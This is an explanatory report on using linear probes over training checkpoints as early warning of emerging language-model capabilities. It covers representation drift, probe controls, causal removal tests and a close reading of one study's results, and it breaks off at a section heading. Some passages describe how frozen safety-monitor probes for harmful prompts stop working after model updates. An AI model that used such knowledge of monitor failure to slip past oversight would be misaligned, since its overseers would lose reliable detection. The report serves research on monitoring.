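# Linear probes as early warning of emerging capabilities, and the problem of representation drift

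## Linear probes, checkpoints and emergence

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a neural network's internal activations. Researchers use probes to find out what a network's intermediate computations contain, and some developers use them as low-compute monitors for language models. A developer can also save copies of a network throughout training and fit a probe to each one. The probes might give early warning of an ability by showing it forming before it appears in the network's answers. But training keeps rearranging the activations, so a probe's score can change for reasons unrelated to the ability.

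### Activations, layers and checkpoints

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes one vector of numbers per token, called an activation or hidden state. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six small models on tasks such as sorting and multiplication. They range in size from two layers with activations of 128 numbers to twelve layers with activations of 1,024. A twenty-token prompt therefore produces 240 activation vectors in the largest model, and a probe normally reads just one of them.

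The activation vectors depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on a batch of examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. The same prompt produces different activations at the same layer and position when run through two checkpoints of the same model.

Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps and less often after that, for a total of 206 or 256 checkpoints for most models. Researchers without the resources to train large models rely on public collections of checkpoints. The most used is Pythia, which has 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 language models. The Allen Institute for AI has also released intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models.

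### The linear probe

The method goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: each has adjustable parts of its own, but taking a reading leaves the network as it was. In the simplest case the label has two values, say "harmful prompt" and "harmless prompt", and the probe computes a score from the activation *h*:

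*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression, the usual choice of probe, turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), and predicts "harmful" when this is above one half, which happens when *s* is above zero. With more than two labels, *w* becomes a matrix *W* with a row for each label, and the probabilities are softmax(*Wh* + *b*), the formula Alain and Bengio give. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that minimise cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability the probe gives to the correct label. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A bad starting point for the fitting is therefore unlikely to be the reason a probe does worse at a later checkpoint.

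Overfitting is a more serious worry. With activations of 768 numbers, the width of Billa's 85-million-parameter model, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 160 prompts, even a random one. Alain and Bengio warn that measurements from such an overfitted probe would be meaningless. Researchers therefore split the labelled examples into a training set, which they use to fit the probe, and a held-out set, which they use to test it. Held-out accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. This report follows *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) in calling content decodable when a freshly fitted linear probe can read it, and measures success on held-out examples. Content can be decodable even if the network does not use it in later computation.

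The score of a probe on the untrained network is also a better baseline for these scores than chance. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before the network had been trained. The test error was 8% for a probe on the input and 2% for a probe on the random features of the untrained layers.

For two-valued labels, many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, point out that AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Adding 3 to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but may sharply reduce accuracy at the old cut-off of zero. The two measures can therefore lead to different conclusions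 about whether a probe still works as training proceeds.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained logistic probes to flag harmful prompts, personal information and two other safety-relevant conditions. Each condition had up to 1,000 examples, balanced between the two labels where possible, with 70% for training and 30% held out. Duan removed exact duplicates and kept prompts built from the same template on the same side of the split, because a probe can otherwise score well by detecting templates from its training data. The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt at six depths.

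In a trained image network, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell at almost every successive layer, which would favor probing the deepest one. In language models, the deepest layer is not always best. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models prompts that assign tasks to named entities and then ask for one entity's task. At the end of training, probe accuracy for the answer in Pythia-1.4B was 0.317 higher at the best layer than at the final layer. Trying every layer and reporting the best held-out score biases the result upward because the scores are noisy, and the bias can differ between checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their older plots for this reason. They either fixed a middle layer beforehand or chose the layer on a separate validation set, and kept the test set for the final number.

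Token position affects how well a probe transfers between checkpoints, as well as its accuracy. *Represented but misread* (2026) took probes for the authorship of a text from base models and applied them to the same models after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At positions inside the text, the probes lost little, at most 0.15 in d′ averaged across models, where d′ is the gap between the two classes' scores in units of their spread. They transferred less well at the position where the model forms its answer. This complicates monitoring for new abilities, because the answer position is the natural place to look.

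### Emergence during a training run

In this literature, "emergence" first referred to a difference between finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Early warning instead concerns a single model during training, where an emergence event is the first time performance crosses a stated threshold and stays above it.

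Billa gives a good working definition of emergence as accuracy of at least 50% at three successive checkpoints, measured on 1,000 examples per task. By this rule, the smallest model learned the hardest level of modular arithmetic at step 16,000 and the 85-million-parameter model at step 6,000. The exact numbers in the rule don't matter much for the hard tasks. Billa tried thresholds from 30% to 70% and windows of three, five and ten checkpoints, and the internal change that the study tracks came before emergence every time. The threshold is more questionable for easy tasks such as parity, where the only answers are ODD and EVEN, so a model that always gives the same answer already scores about half.

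The threshold should also be absolute. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, at first dated events by the step at which a run reached half of its own maximum score. Howe switched to fixed criteria after a single outlier late in training changed the maximum and therefore the date of the event. A relative threshold is also poorly suited to early warning because nobody knows a run's maximum until the run is over.

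The same ability can also appear at different times in training runs that differ in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and other chance elements of training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten copies of each Pythia model, each trained with a different seed. It dates an ability to the first step at which the model's most likely next token is correct, estimated as the midpoint between two saved checkpoints. That step varied between copies, though larger models tended to acquire the same ability earlier. When an ability appeared in one run is therefore a poor predictor of when it will appear in the next, and a developer who wants early warning has to monitor the run in progress.

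*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that apparently sudden jumps in capability come mostly from the choice of metric. If a task requires *L* correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, exact-match accuracy is roughly *p* to the power *L*. For a five-token answer, a steady rise in *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier authors had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

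That explains a lot, but probably not everything. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and certain translation tasks, the jumps remain when the metric is changed. Howe's measurements of copying in Pythia suggest the same within a training run. Howe measured how much better the model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears, using nats, a continuous unit of log-probability. The advantage was 0.022 nats after about 1.07 billion tokens of training and 9.7 at the next checkpoint Howe tested, at about 2.1 billion. The rise may have been smooth between those checkpoints, but it can't be attributed to an all-or-nothing metric because the measure is continuous.

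The dispute matters for early warning because a smooth metric that rises well before accuracy might serve as the warning, or even as the definition of the event. Billa tracked the log-probability of the correct answer and found that it crossed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy crossed 50%. But at that midpoint the models typically got between 0% and 15% of answers right. They could not do the task in any ordinary sense, which is a good reason to define the event by accuracy and treat log-probability as one more possible precursor.

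### The monitoring loop

A behavioural test can detect an ability only once the model displays it, which may be too late if the ability is dangerous. Howe gives this as the reason for forecasting, since laboratories would like to know about an ability before the model has it. Probes might provide this warning because some layers of a network have to compute the information needed for an answer and later layers have to turn it into output, and the two parts need not develop at the same time during training. If the information comes first, a probe could detect it while the model's answers are still wrong.

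Before training begins, the developer chooses a set of labelled prompts for one named ability. Billa used 200 per task. The set has to stay the same throughout, since a change in the prompts could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model. At each checkpoint, the developer runs the prompts through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer and position. Billa used the final layer, at the positions where the answer belongs. The developer then trains a probe on these activations. Billa used a logistic regression to predict the correct output token, with 80% of the examples for training and 20% held out. The developer plots the probe's held-out accuracy alongside the model's own accuracy at the same step, then decides whether to carry on, test the model's behaviour more thoroughly, or stop the run. A rule for that decision is useful only if it leaves time to act before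 the ability emerges and seldom triggers in runs where the ability never emerges.

Each point on the curve is measured on only 40 prompts (20% of 200), so where each answer is a single token, one prompt changes the accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. At a true accuracy of 80%, the sampling error alone is about six points, so a five-point rise between two checkpoints could easily be noise. Probing also took about 146 of the 231 GPU-hours in Billa's whole project, although Billa estimates that about 30 would have been enough for the checkpoints around the emergence events.

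The first step also limits the method, because someone has to think of the ability and write labelled examples of it before the model has it. A probe for multi-digit addition, for example, gives no warning about other abilities.

### Coordinates that training keeps changing

The loop does not specify whether to use the same probe at step 20,000 as at step 10,000. For a refitted probe, the researcher trains a new probe at every checkpoint, which shows whether the information is linearly readable there at all. A frozen probe keeps the *w* and *b* from one checkpoint, and the researcher applies it unchanged to activations from the others, which shows whether the information still lies along the same direction. An aligned probe is a frozen probe applied to corrected activations. The researcher fits a map between the two checkpoints' activations on the same prompts, then uses it to convert the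 new activations into the old coordinates before applying the probe.

Whether a probe is frozen or refitted can change the conclusion. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a language model through reinforcement learning on coding problems. The accuracy of a frozen probe from the starting checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted along the way fell only to 0.792. Someone with only the frozen probe's results would have attributed the whole loss of 0.150 to the model, but refitting recovers about half of it. Dingeto reports a starker case, in which frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. An alignment map fitted without labels restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, which shows that the information was still present.

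A frozen probe can fail because each weight in *w* applies to one coordinate of *h*, and training corrects the network's output without holding those coordinates in place. If one layer starts to encode a quantity along a different direction and the next layer adjusts to match, the output can stay the same while the probe's weights no longer fit the new direction. This is representation drift, a change in where and how activations encode information rather than in what they encode. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint avoids stale weights, but each point on the curve then comes from a different probe, and the score can rise because the same information has become easier to separate.

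Drift is also uneven over time. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained image classifiers for thousands of passes through the data and compared each layer with itself at different times, partly by comparing probes fitted at those times. Each layer's representation stayed fairly similar for long stretches, with quicker changes between them. It also kept changing somewhat after the network fitted its training examples perfectly. A probe that works throughout one stable stretch may therefore still fail at the next transition.

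## What probe accuracy shows and what it leaves open

Drift complicates comparisons between checkpoints, but even one score at one checkpoint is hard to interpret. Suppose a probe decodes the right answer to 90% of held-out problems from a model's activations. The score shows only that the answer is decodable. A developer would need separate evidence to conclude that the network worked the answer out, that later layers use it, or that the model can solve the problems. Early warning depends most on the last of these.

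### Decodable, computed, used

A probe can score well by reading information that was already in the network's input. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an example from a network that builds candidate drug molecules piece by piece. Probes predicted a molecule's drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the same network with random weights. For the other chemical properties, training raised the score by at most 0.036. Yet only the trained network generates good molecules. High probe scores were therefore no evidence that the network had computed anything or could perform its task.

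A network can also encode information that doesn't help it with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some encoders saw only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for encoders trained on the same amount of ordinary text. The probe was the same small nonlinear network in both cases. In an artificial version of the task, they inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the letter well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller encoders kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that the problem is worse for wide networks.

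A model can also use information that a linear probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects' positions influenced the model's answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, the probe could easily read the count at those positions, but changing the activations had no effect on the answer. A low probe score is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the information. It shows that a linear probe failed at one layer and position, and the network may hold the information elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

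### How a probe can succeed without the network's help

A layer with random weights can preserve information that a probe can read. If an untrained layer multiplies its input *x* by a random matrix *R*, its output is *h* = *Rx*. When *R* is invertible and some weights *w* read a label from *x*, the weights *R*^(−T)*w* (the inverse of *R*, transposed, times *w*) read the same label from *h*, because they give the same score for every input. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps and mix tokens together, so the argument is only approximate for them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three current language models for individual features, then repeated the search with random weights. The random models scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and the trained ones between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input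 tokens that survive the random layers.

A probe can also score highly by relying on individual words. In the tense experiment, Ravichander and colleagues also tested an encoder that just adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence and ignores their order. A probe on this encoder reached 82.4% accuracy, about half a percentage point below a probe on a recurrent network that processes the words in sequence. Tense mostly follows from which verb forms are in the sentence, so a probe can identify it even if the network doesn't understand the sentence.

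With too few training examples, a probe can also fit perfectly for purely geometric reasons. A linear probe on activations of *d* numbers has *d* + 1 adjustable parameters, the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the two labels are coded as +1 and −1, requiring *w* · *h* + *b* to equal the label for each of *n* examples gives *n* linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns. When *n* is at most *d* + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three such points under any labelling, but no line can separate the four corners of a square when opposite corners share a label.

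The guarantee ends at *d* + 1 points, but a linear probe can still separate half of all possible labellings of 2(*d* + 1) points. Even for Billa's narrowest model, that is 258 prompts, well above the 160 in the training set.

Held-out examples expose this kind of memorisation unless they share irrelevant features with the training prompts. If the same words appear in both sets, a probe that has memorised a label for each word will score well on both.

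### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Shuffling the labels is the easiest control. The researcher permutes the labels among the training examples, refits the probe with the same settings and scores it on held-out examples, where it should perform at chance. If it does better, information is leaking between the two sets. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a score luck alone can produce.

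In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used this control on a model that steers a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Their probes estimated how much of the task remained. Probes trained on real labels still did much better than probes trained on shuffled labels when they replaced the linear probe with much more flexible ones, so the probe's flexibility could not explain the result.

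Shuffling all the labels together also destroys patterns that the researcher may want to keep in the comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning would work when patched into a computation. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position can't fully explain their performance.

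Comparison with an untrained network rules out a different explanation, that the architecture and input alone account for the probe's accuracy. This takes almost no extra compute in a training run because the checkpoint at step zero can serve as the untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons routine. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found "emotional" activity in a dead fish. In the paper's own version, a simple probe on the activations of BERT, an older language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance even though the model's weights were entirely random. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes some false findings of this kind, but effects that look large compared with chance and small compared with a randomised network are harder to deal with.

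The result of a comparison with random weights depends heavily on which weights the researcher randomises. Ravichander and colleagues started most of their encoders with word vectors that other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When they used random word vectors instead and trained the encoders as before, tense accuracy for one recurrent encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So most of what the probe had found came from the trained word vectors rather than the encoder's own training. Comparing with a fully random network would not have shown this, because such a network lacks both the trained vectors and the trained layers. To test whether the upper layers compute something, a researcher should keep the trained word vectors and randomise only the layers above them. The dead-salmon paper also suggests resetting a single block, or comparing with a partly trained checkpoint. For early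 warning, the partly trained checkpoint seems the most relevant, because the developer wants to know what has changed since that checkpoint.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, from a set of 45 tags. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all contexts. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. It can also score well on held-out sentences, because they contain many of the same words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

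On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, which is a good argument for keeping probes linear.

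Hewitt and Liang also compared both of ELMo's layers with an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. The control accuracies here follow by subtraction:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on trained word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

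Probes on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than probes on the untrained network, but their selectivity is nearly eleven points higher because the random tags are harder to learn from that layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that these probes depend less on recognising individual words and more on something the network has learned.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That inference seems too strong when selectivity is tracked over training. Selectivity can rise because words become harder to identify from the activations, even if accuracy on the real task stays flat or falls. From ELMo's first layer to its second, for example, selectivity rises while accuracy on the real task falls. Reports of selectivity at successive checkpoints should therefore plot accuracy on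 the real task and on the control task separately.

The control task also has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task looks nothing like language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it has one fixed tag, so the best possible model simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, though the paper's other tests had ranked it the best. The paper explains that the representations may still help a probe learn random tags.

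### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard the probe has to work. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, using as few bits as possible. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total cost in bits is

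*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | their activations)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on blocks 1 to *i*. The first block has no probe to help it, so with two possible labels each one costs a full bit. After that, a label to which the probe gives probability 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits. A probe that finds the pattern after twenty examples therefore produces a much shorter code than one that needs two thousand, even if both end up equally accurate.

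Code length, the number of bits needed to transmit the tags, can distinguish real tags from random ones when accuracy does not. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten probe settings they tried at this layer, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

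Voita and Titov also compared trained weights with random ones, again keeping the trained word vectors. Tagging accuracy was 97.8% for the trained first layer and 95.7% for the random one, but the code for the random layer was about 50% longer (294 against 192 kilobits). A short code rules out the possibility that a flexible probe and a lot of data made up for weak structure in the activations. However, their datasets had hundreds of thousands of labels. With 200 prompts per ability, the early blocks would each contain a handful of examples, and the result would be much noisier.

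### Surface cues and changed inputs

A bag-of-words floor is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only which words a prompt contains and how often. If a probe on the activations can't beat it, the network has added nothing beyond what word counts provide. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires its compositional moral probe to beat such a floor by at least ten percentage points at each checkpoint. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions in training, uses a stricter baseline, the strongest classifier it can build from surface differences between the two sets of items. It also adds a test with randomised labels. Probe accuracy that rises over training but stays below such a floor may only mean that words are becoming easier to identify from the activations.

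Researchers can also use different cue words in the training and held-out sets. Ravichander and colleagues did this and still found accuracy of around 80%, which their probes could not have reached by memorising a tense for each verb. But similar words have similar vectors, so a probe trained on "walked" may recognise "jumped" without using anything computed in the layers above.

Changing the input is a stricter test because it shows which part of the input the probe depends on. Bhardwaj and colleagues' first probe explained 95% of the variance in a robot's task progress. They then swapped the object in the robot's instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and left the images alone. The probe's output hardly changed, even though the robot in the images was now handling the wrong object, so the probe was probably relying on the images alone. They then trained a new probe on a deeper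 layer and included swapped instructions in its training examples. This probe responded to the instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary examples.

### Removing or adding the probe's direction

None of these controls shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. For that, researchers change the activations and watch the model's behaviour. If *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, the replacement

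*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

removes everything along the probe's direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The probe then gives every input the same score. If the model also gets worse at the task, it apparently needed something along that direction. Adding a multiple of *ŵ* instead tests whether the direction can influence behaviour. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) developed the removal test for language models and found that a high probe score did not mean the model used the property.

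Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested small networks that predict strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the network needs to know which type it opened last. A probe could estimate the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values. Removing the depth directions did not hurt the networks' performance on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism probably does use the probes' directions, because removing them inside the attention calculation itself sharply reduced attention to the correct bracket. Without that last test, the results would suggest that the information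 was decodable but unused.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) raises a more general objection to removing a single direction. Suppose a network stores a label twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removal leaves (0, *y*). The original probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. Jiang refitted probes after removal in several small networks, and they recovered their old accuracy, which in one case was 1.000 both before removal and after refitting. Because the information is still there, neither a large drop in task performance nor the absence of one shows whether the network needs it.

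Jiang's remedy is to fit a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Removing all these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. The models therefore relied heavily on information that had seemed irrelevant to the task. The probe also scored highest several blocks later than the layer where removing a single direction did the most damage, so a high score is a poor guide to where the network uses the information. A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which features affect the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe into smaller features and switched some of them off. Switching off the features most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as switching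 off features chosen partly by how active they were.

In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher proposes running a removal test, called a "necessity check", at every checkpoint. The check first computes the direction between the average activations of the two classes. It then computes a second version that removes the main source of variation within each class, perhaps formality or sentence length. If the two directions are close (a cosine of at least 0.80), the check uses the first, and otherwise the second. It removes the chosen direction at every token and measures the change in behaviour with a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, or the change goes the wrong way, the check raises an alarm. The alarm means only that the check has not shown that the behaviour depends on the probe's direction.

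The post reports 22 test cases from four model families, covering refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). In 17 cases the check found a direction that affected behaviour, and in the other five it raised an alarm. This is suggestive at best, because the author chose the 0.80 cut-off on the same data and doubts that it will carry over to other behaviours. Jiang's objection also applies, since the check removes one direction and the model may hold another copy.

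A more basic problem for early warning is that a removal test needs some behaviour to disrupt. The models in the forum post could already refuse and flatter, but a model that gets no multiplication problems right can't get worse at multiplication. Before an ability emerges, the test could at most measure a change in something like the log-probability of the correct answer.

### When prediction is enough

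Arguably, an early-warning signal only has to predict the ability, even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. The robot study gives some support to this argument. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer the robot by adding 0.2 to its apparent progress at the first layer. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not move towards those from later in the task. They then used the same kind of probe to detect failures by flagging when progress fell too far behind the expected schedule. It performed about as well as detectors trained on labelled failures.

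The reply holds when the probe's score rose before the ability appeared in earlier training runs and stayed low in runs where it never appeared, and when the new run resembles those earlier ones. The score must also change during training. A probe that scores 0.581 before training and 0.586 after it, as in the molecule network, gives no information about timing, however accurate it is. Causal evidence matters more when the new run differs from the old ones, because a signal that accompanied the ability before may not accompany it again. Causal evidence is also essential if the developer plans to suppress the ability by removing the probe's direction.

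Even a detector that works may catch fewer kinds of failure than its test results suggest. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested theirs by degrading the robot's camera images with, for example, noise, blur and colour shifts. The detector used the first-layer probe, which had not responded to the swapped instruction, so it would presumably miss a robot that was steadily moving the apple after being told to move the pear.

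## Whether information becomes readable before behaviour changes

Around 2020, researchers began fitting probes at successive points of pretraining to find out when a language model learns what. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained ALBERT for a million steps. Their linear probes for parts of speech and phrase structure improved quickly in the first 100,000 steps, then stopped improving. Probes for semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked around step 150,000, then declined slightly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, tested a similar model, RoBERTa, at about 62 checkpoints. Their linear probes for linguistic labels made 97% of their improvement in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, RoBERTa took more than half of training to get that close to its best score, and it barely learned many of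 the reasoning tasks.

Neither study shows whether probes give advance notice. Both tested factual knowledge by asking the model to fill in blanks, and Liu and colleagues also tested common sense and reasoning through the model's own predictions, so the late results are about behaviour. Liu and colleagues used both probes and behavioural tests only for grammar. Their behavioural test, which checks whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical near-copy, reached the 97% mark at 36% of training, later than the probes. Early warning would require this order, but the probes and the behavioural test cover different parts of grammar. On some parts of the behavioural test, such as subject-verb agreement, RoBERTa was at least as fast as the probes. A fair comparison requires a probe and a behavioural test for the same task.

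### Billa's eight tasks

Billa made that comparison using six models with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, parity, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. The models learned 142 of these, as judged by the 50% rule. The smallest model never learned to multiply two two-digit numbers, and Billa stopped training the largest one before it was likely to learn this.

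For every model except the largest, Billa compares the refitted probe with the model at the last checkpoint before the model crossed 50%. At the middle level of difficulty, the probes scored 0.70 to 0.99, while the models scored 0.00 to 0.50. Billa calls this hidden learning and concludes that the activations contain task-relevant information before the model can use it.

The table below shows the results for the smallest model. The last column, which is not in Billa's paper, shows the probe's score raised to the power of the answer's length, for reasons explained after the table.

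| Task | Answer length | Model, whole answers | Probe, per token | Whole answers implied by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 digits | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Reversing | 5 digits | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Sorting | 5 digits | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Addition | 2–3 digits | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Multiplication | 2–3 digits | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.44–0.58 |
| Modular arithmetic | 1–2 digits | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.62–0.79 |
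| Parity | 3–4 letters | 0.49 | 0.87 | see below |
| Comparison | 4–7 letters | 0.49 | 0.94 | see below |

### Tokens and whole answers

Billa points out that the two scores in each row measure different things. The model gets credit only if the whole answer is right, while the probe gets credit for each correct token. Billa's models read and write one character at a time, so a three-digit sum is three tokens. The last column of the table converts one score into the other using Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, which assumes that errors on different tokens are independent.

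For addition, cubing the probe's 0.75 gives 0.42, close to the model's score of 0.43, so the apparent gap of 0.32 disappears if every sum has three digits. Some sums have only two, which raises the expected score a little, but the remaining difference is small. For multiplication, the formula predicts 0.44 for three-digit products, and the model scored 0.44. In the four larger models that Billa probed, multiplication scores stay within about 0.07 of the three-digit prediction. Addition varies more: in the 7.4-million-parameter model, cubing the probe's 0.80 gives 0.51 for three-digit sums, but the model scored only 0.29.

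Parity and comparison need a different calculation because their answers are words, spelled out letter by letter. Once the first letter of ODD or EVEN is known, the rest follow. A probe that picks the first letter at random, then uses the earlier letters to get the others right, would average one mistake in the seven letters of ODD and EVEN, a score of 0.86. The probe on the smallest model scored 0.87. In the comparison task, the answer is nearly always LESS or GREATER, so the same method would average one mistake in eleven letters, a score of 0.91. The measured score was 0.94.

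The 25-million-parameter model provides an even better reason to discount the comparison task. It passed 50% at step 100, and Billa saved checkpoints every 100 steps, so the previous checkpoint was step 0. The probe's score of 0.97 at that checkpoint must come from an untrained network, and it is as high as any score for this task in the table. Billa acknowledges that probes can score highly on this task even with random weights. The other scores would be much easier to interpret alongside the same untrained-network baseline.

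The gap between the probe and the model's own answers is real for copying, reversing and sorting. A probe that copies each digit correctly with probability 0.81 should get 35% of five-digit answers right if its errors are independent, but the model got almost none right. The sorting result holds even if the errors aren't independent. A probe that gets 2% of tokens wrong can make errors in at most 10% of five-token answers, so at least 90% must be entirely right, but the model sorted 34% correctly.

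The size of these gaps depends on what counts as a token, which the paper does not specify. If the digits are separated by spaces and the probe always gets the spaces right, a score of 0.81 on copying means only 0.66 on the digits and about 0.12 on whole answers. For sorting, the figure would still be about 0.83. The gap for modular arithmetic is more doubtful. Most of its answers have one digit, so the probe's 0.79 looks well above the model's 0.46, but if the score also includes an easy marker at the end of each answer, accuracy on the digit itself falls to about 0.58. Under the same assumption, the probe would score about 0.30 on three-digit addition, which is worse than the model.

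Billa could remove most of this uncertainty by scoring the probe on whole answers, or by reporting the model's own per-token accuracy. For copying, the model's per-token accuracy would probably be low. If its errors were independent, an exact-match score that rounds to 0.00 would mean it got fewer than 35% of tokens right.

The table also can't show lead time, because it covers only one checkpoint per task. The smallest model learned to copy five digits at step 700, so the probe's 0.81 comes from step 600. The model got almost no answers right at step 600 and at least half of them right at step 700. The probe may have reached a high score much earlier, but the table only establishes a warning of 100 steps. Billa fitted probes at every checkpoint, so a plot of probe accuracy per whole answer from step 0 onwards would give a much better estimate of lead time.

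### A second output head

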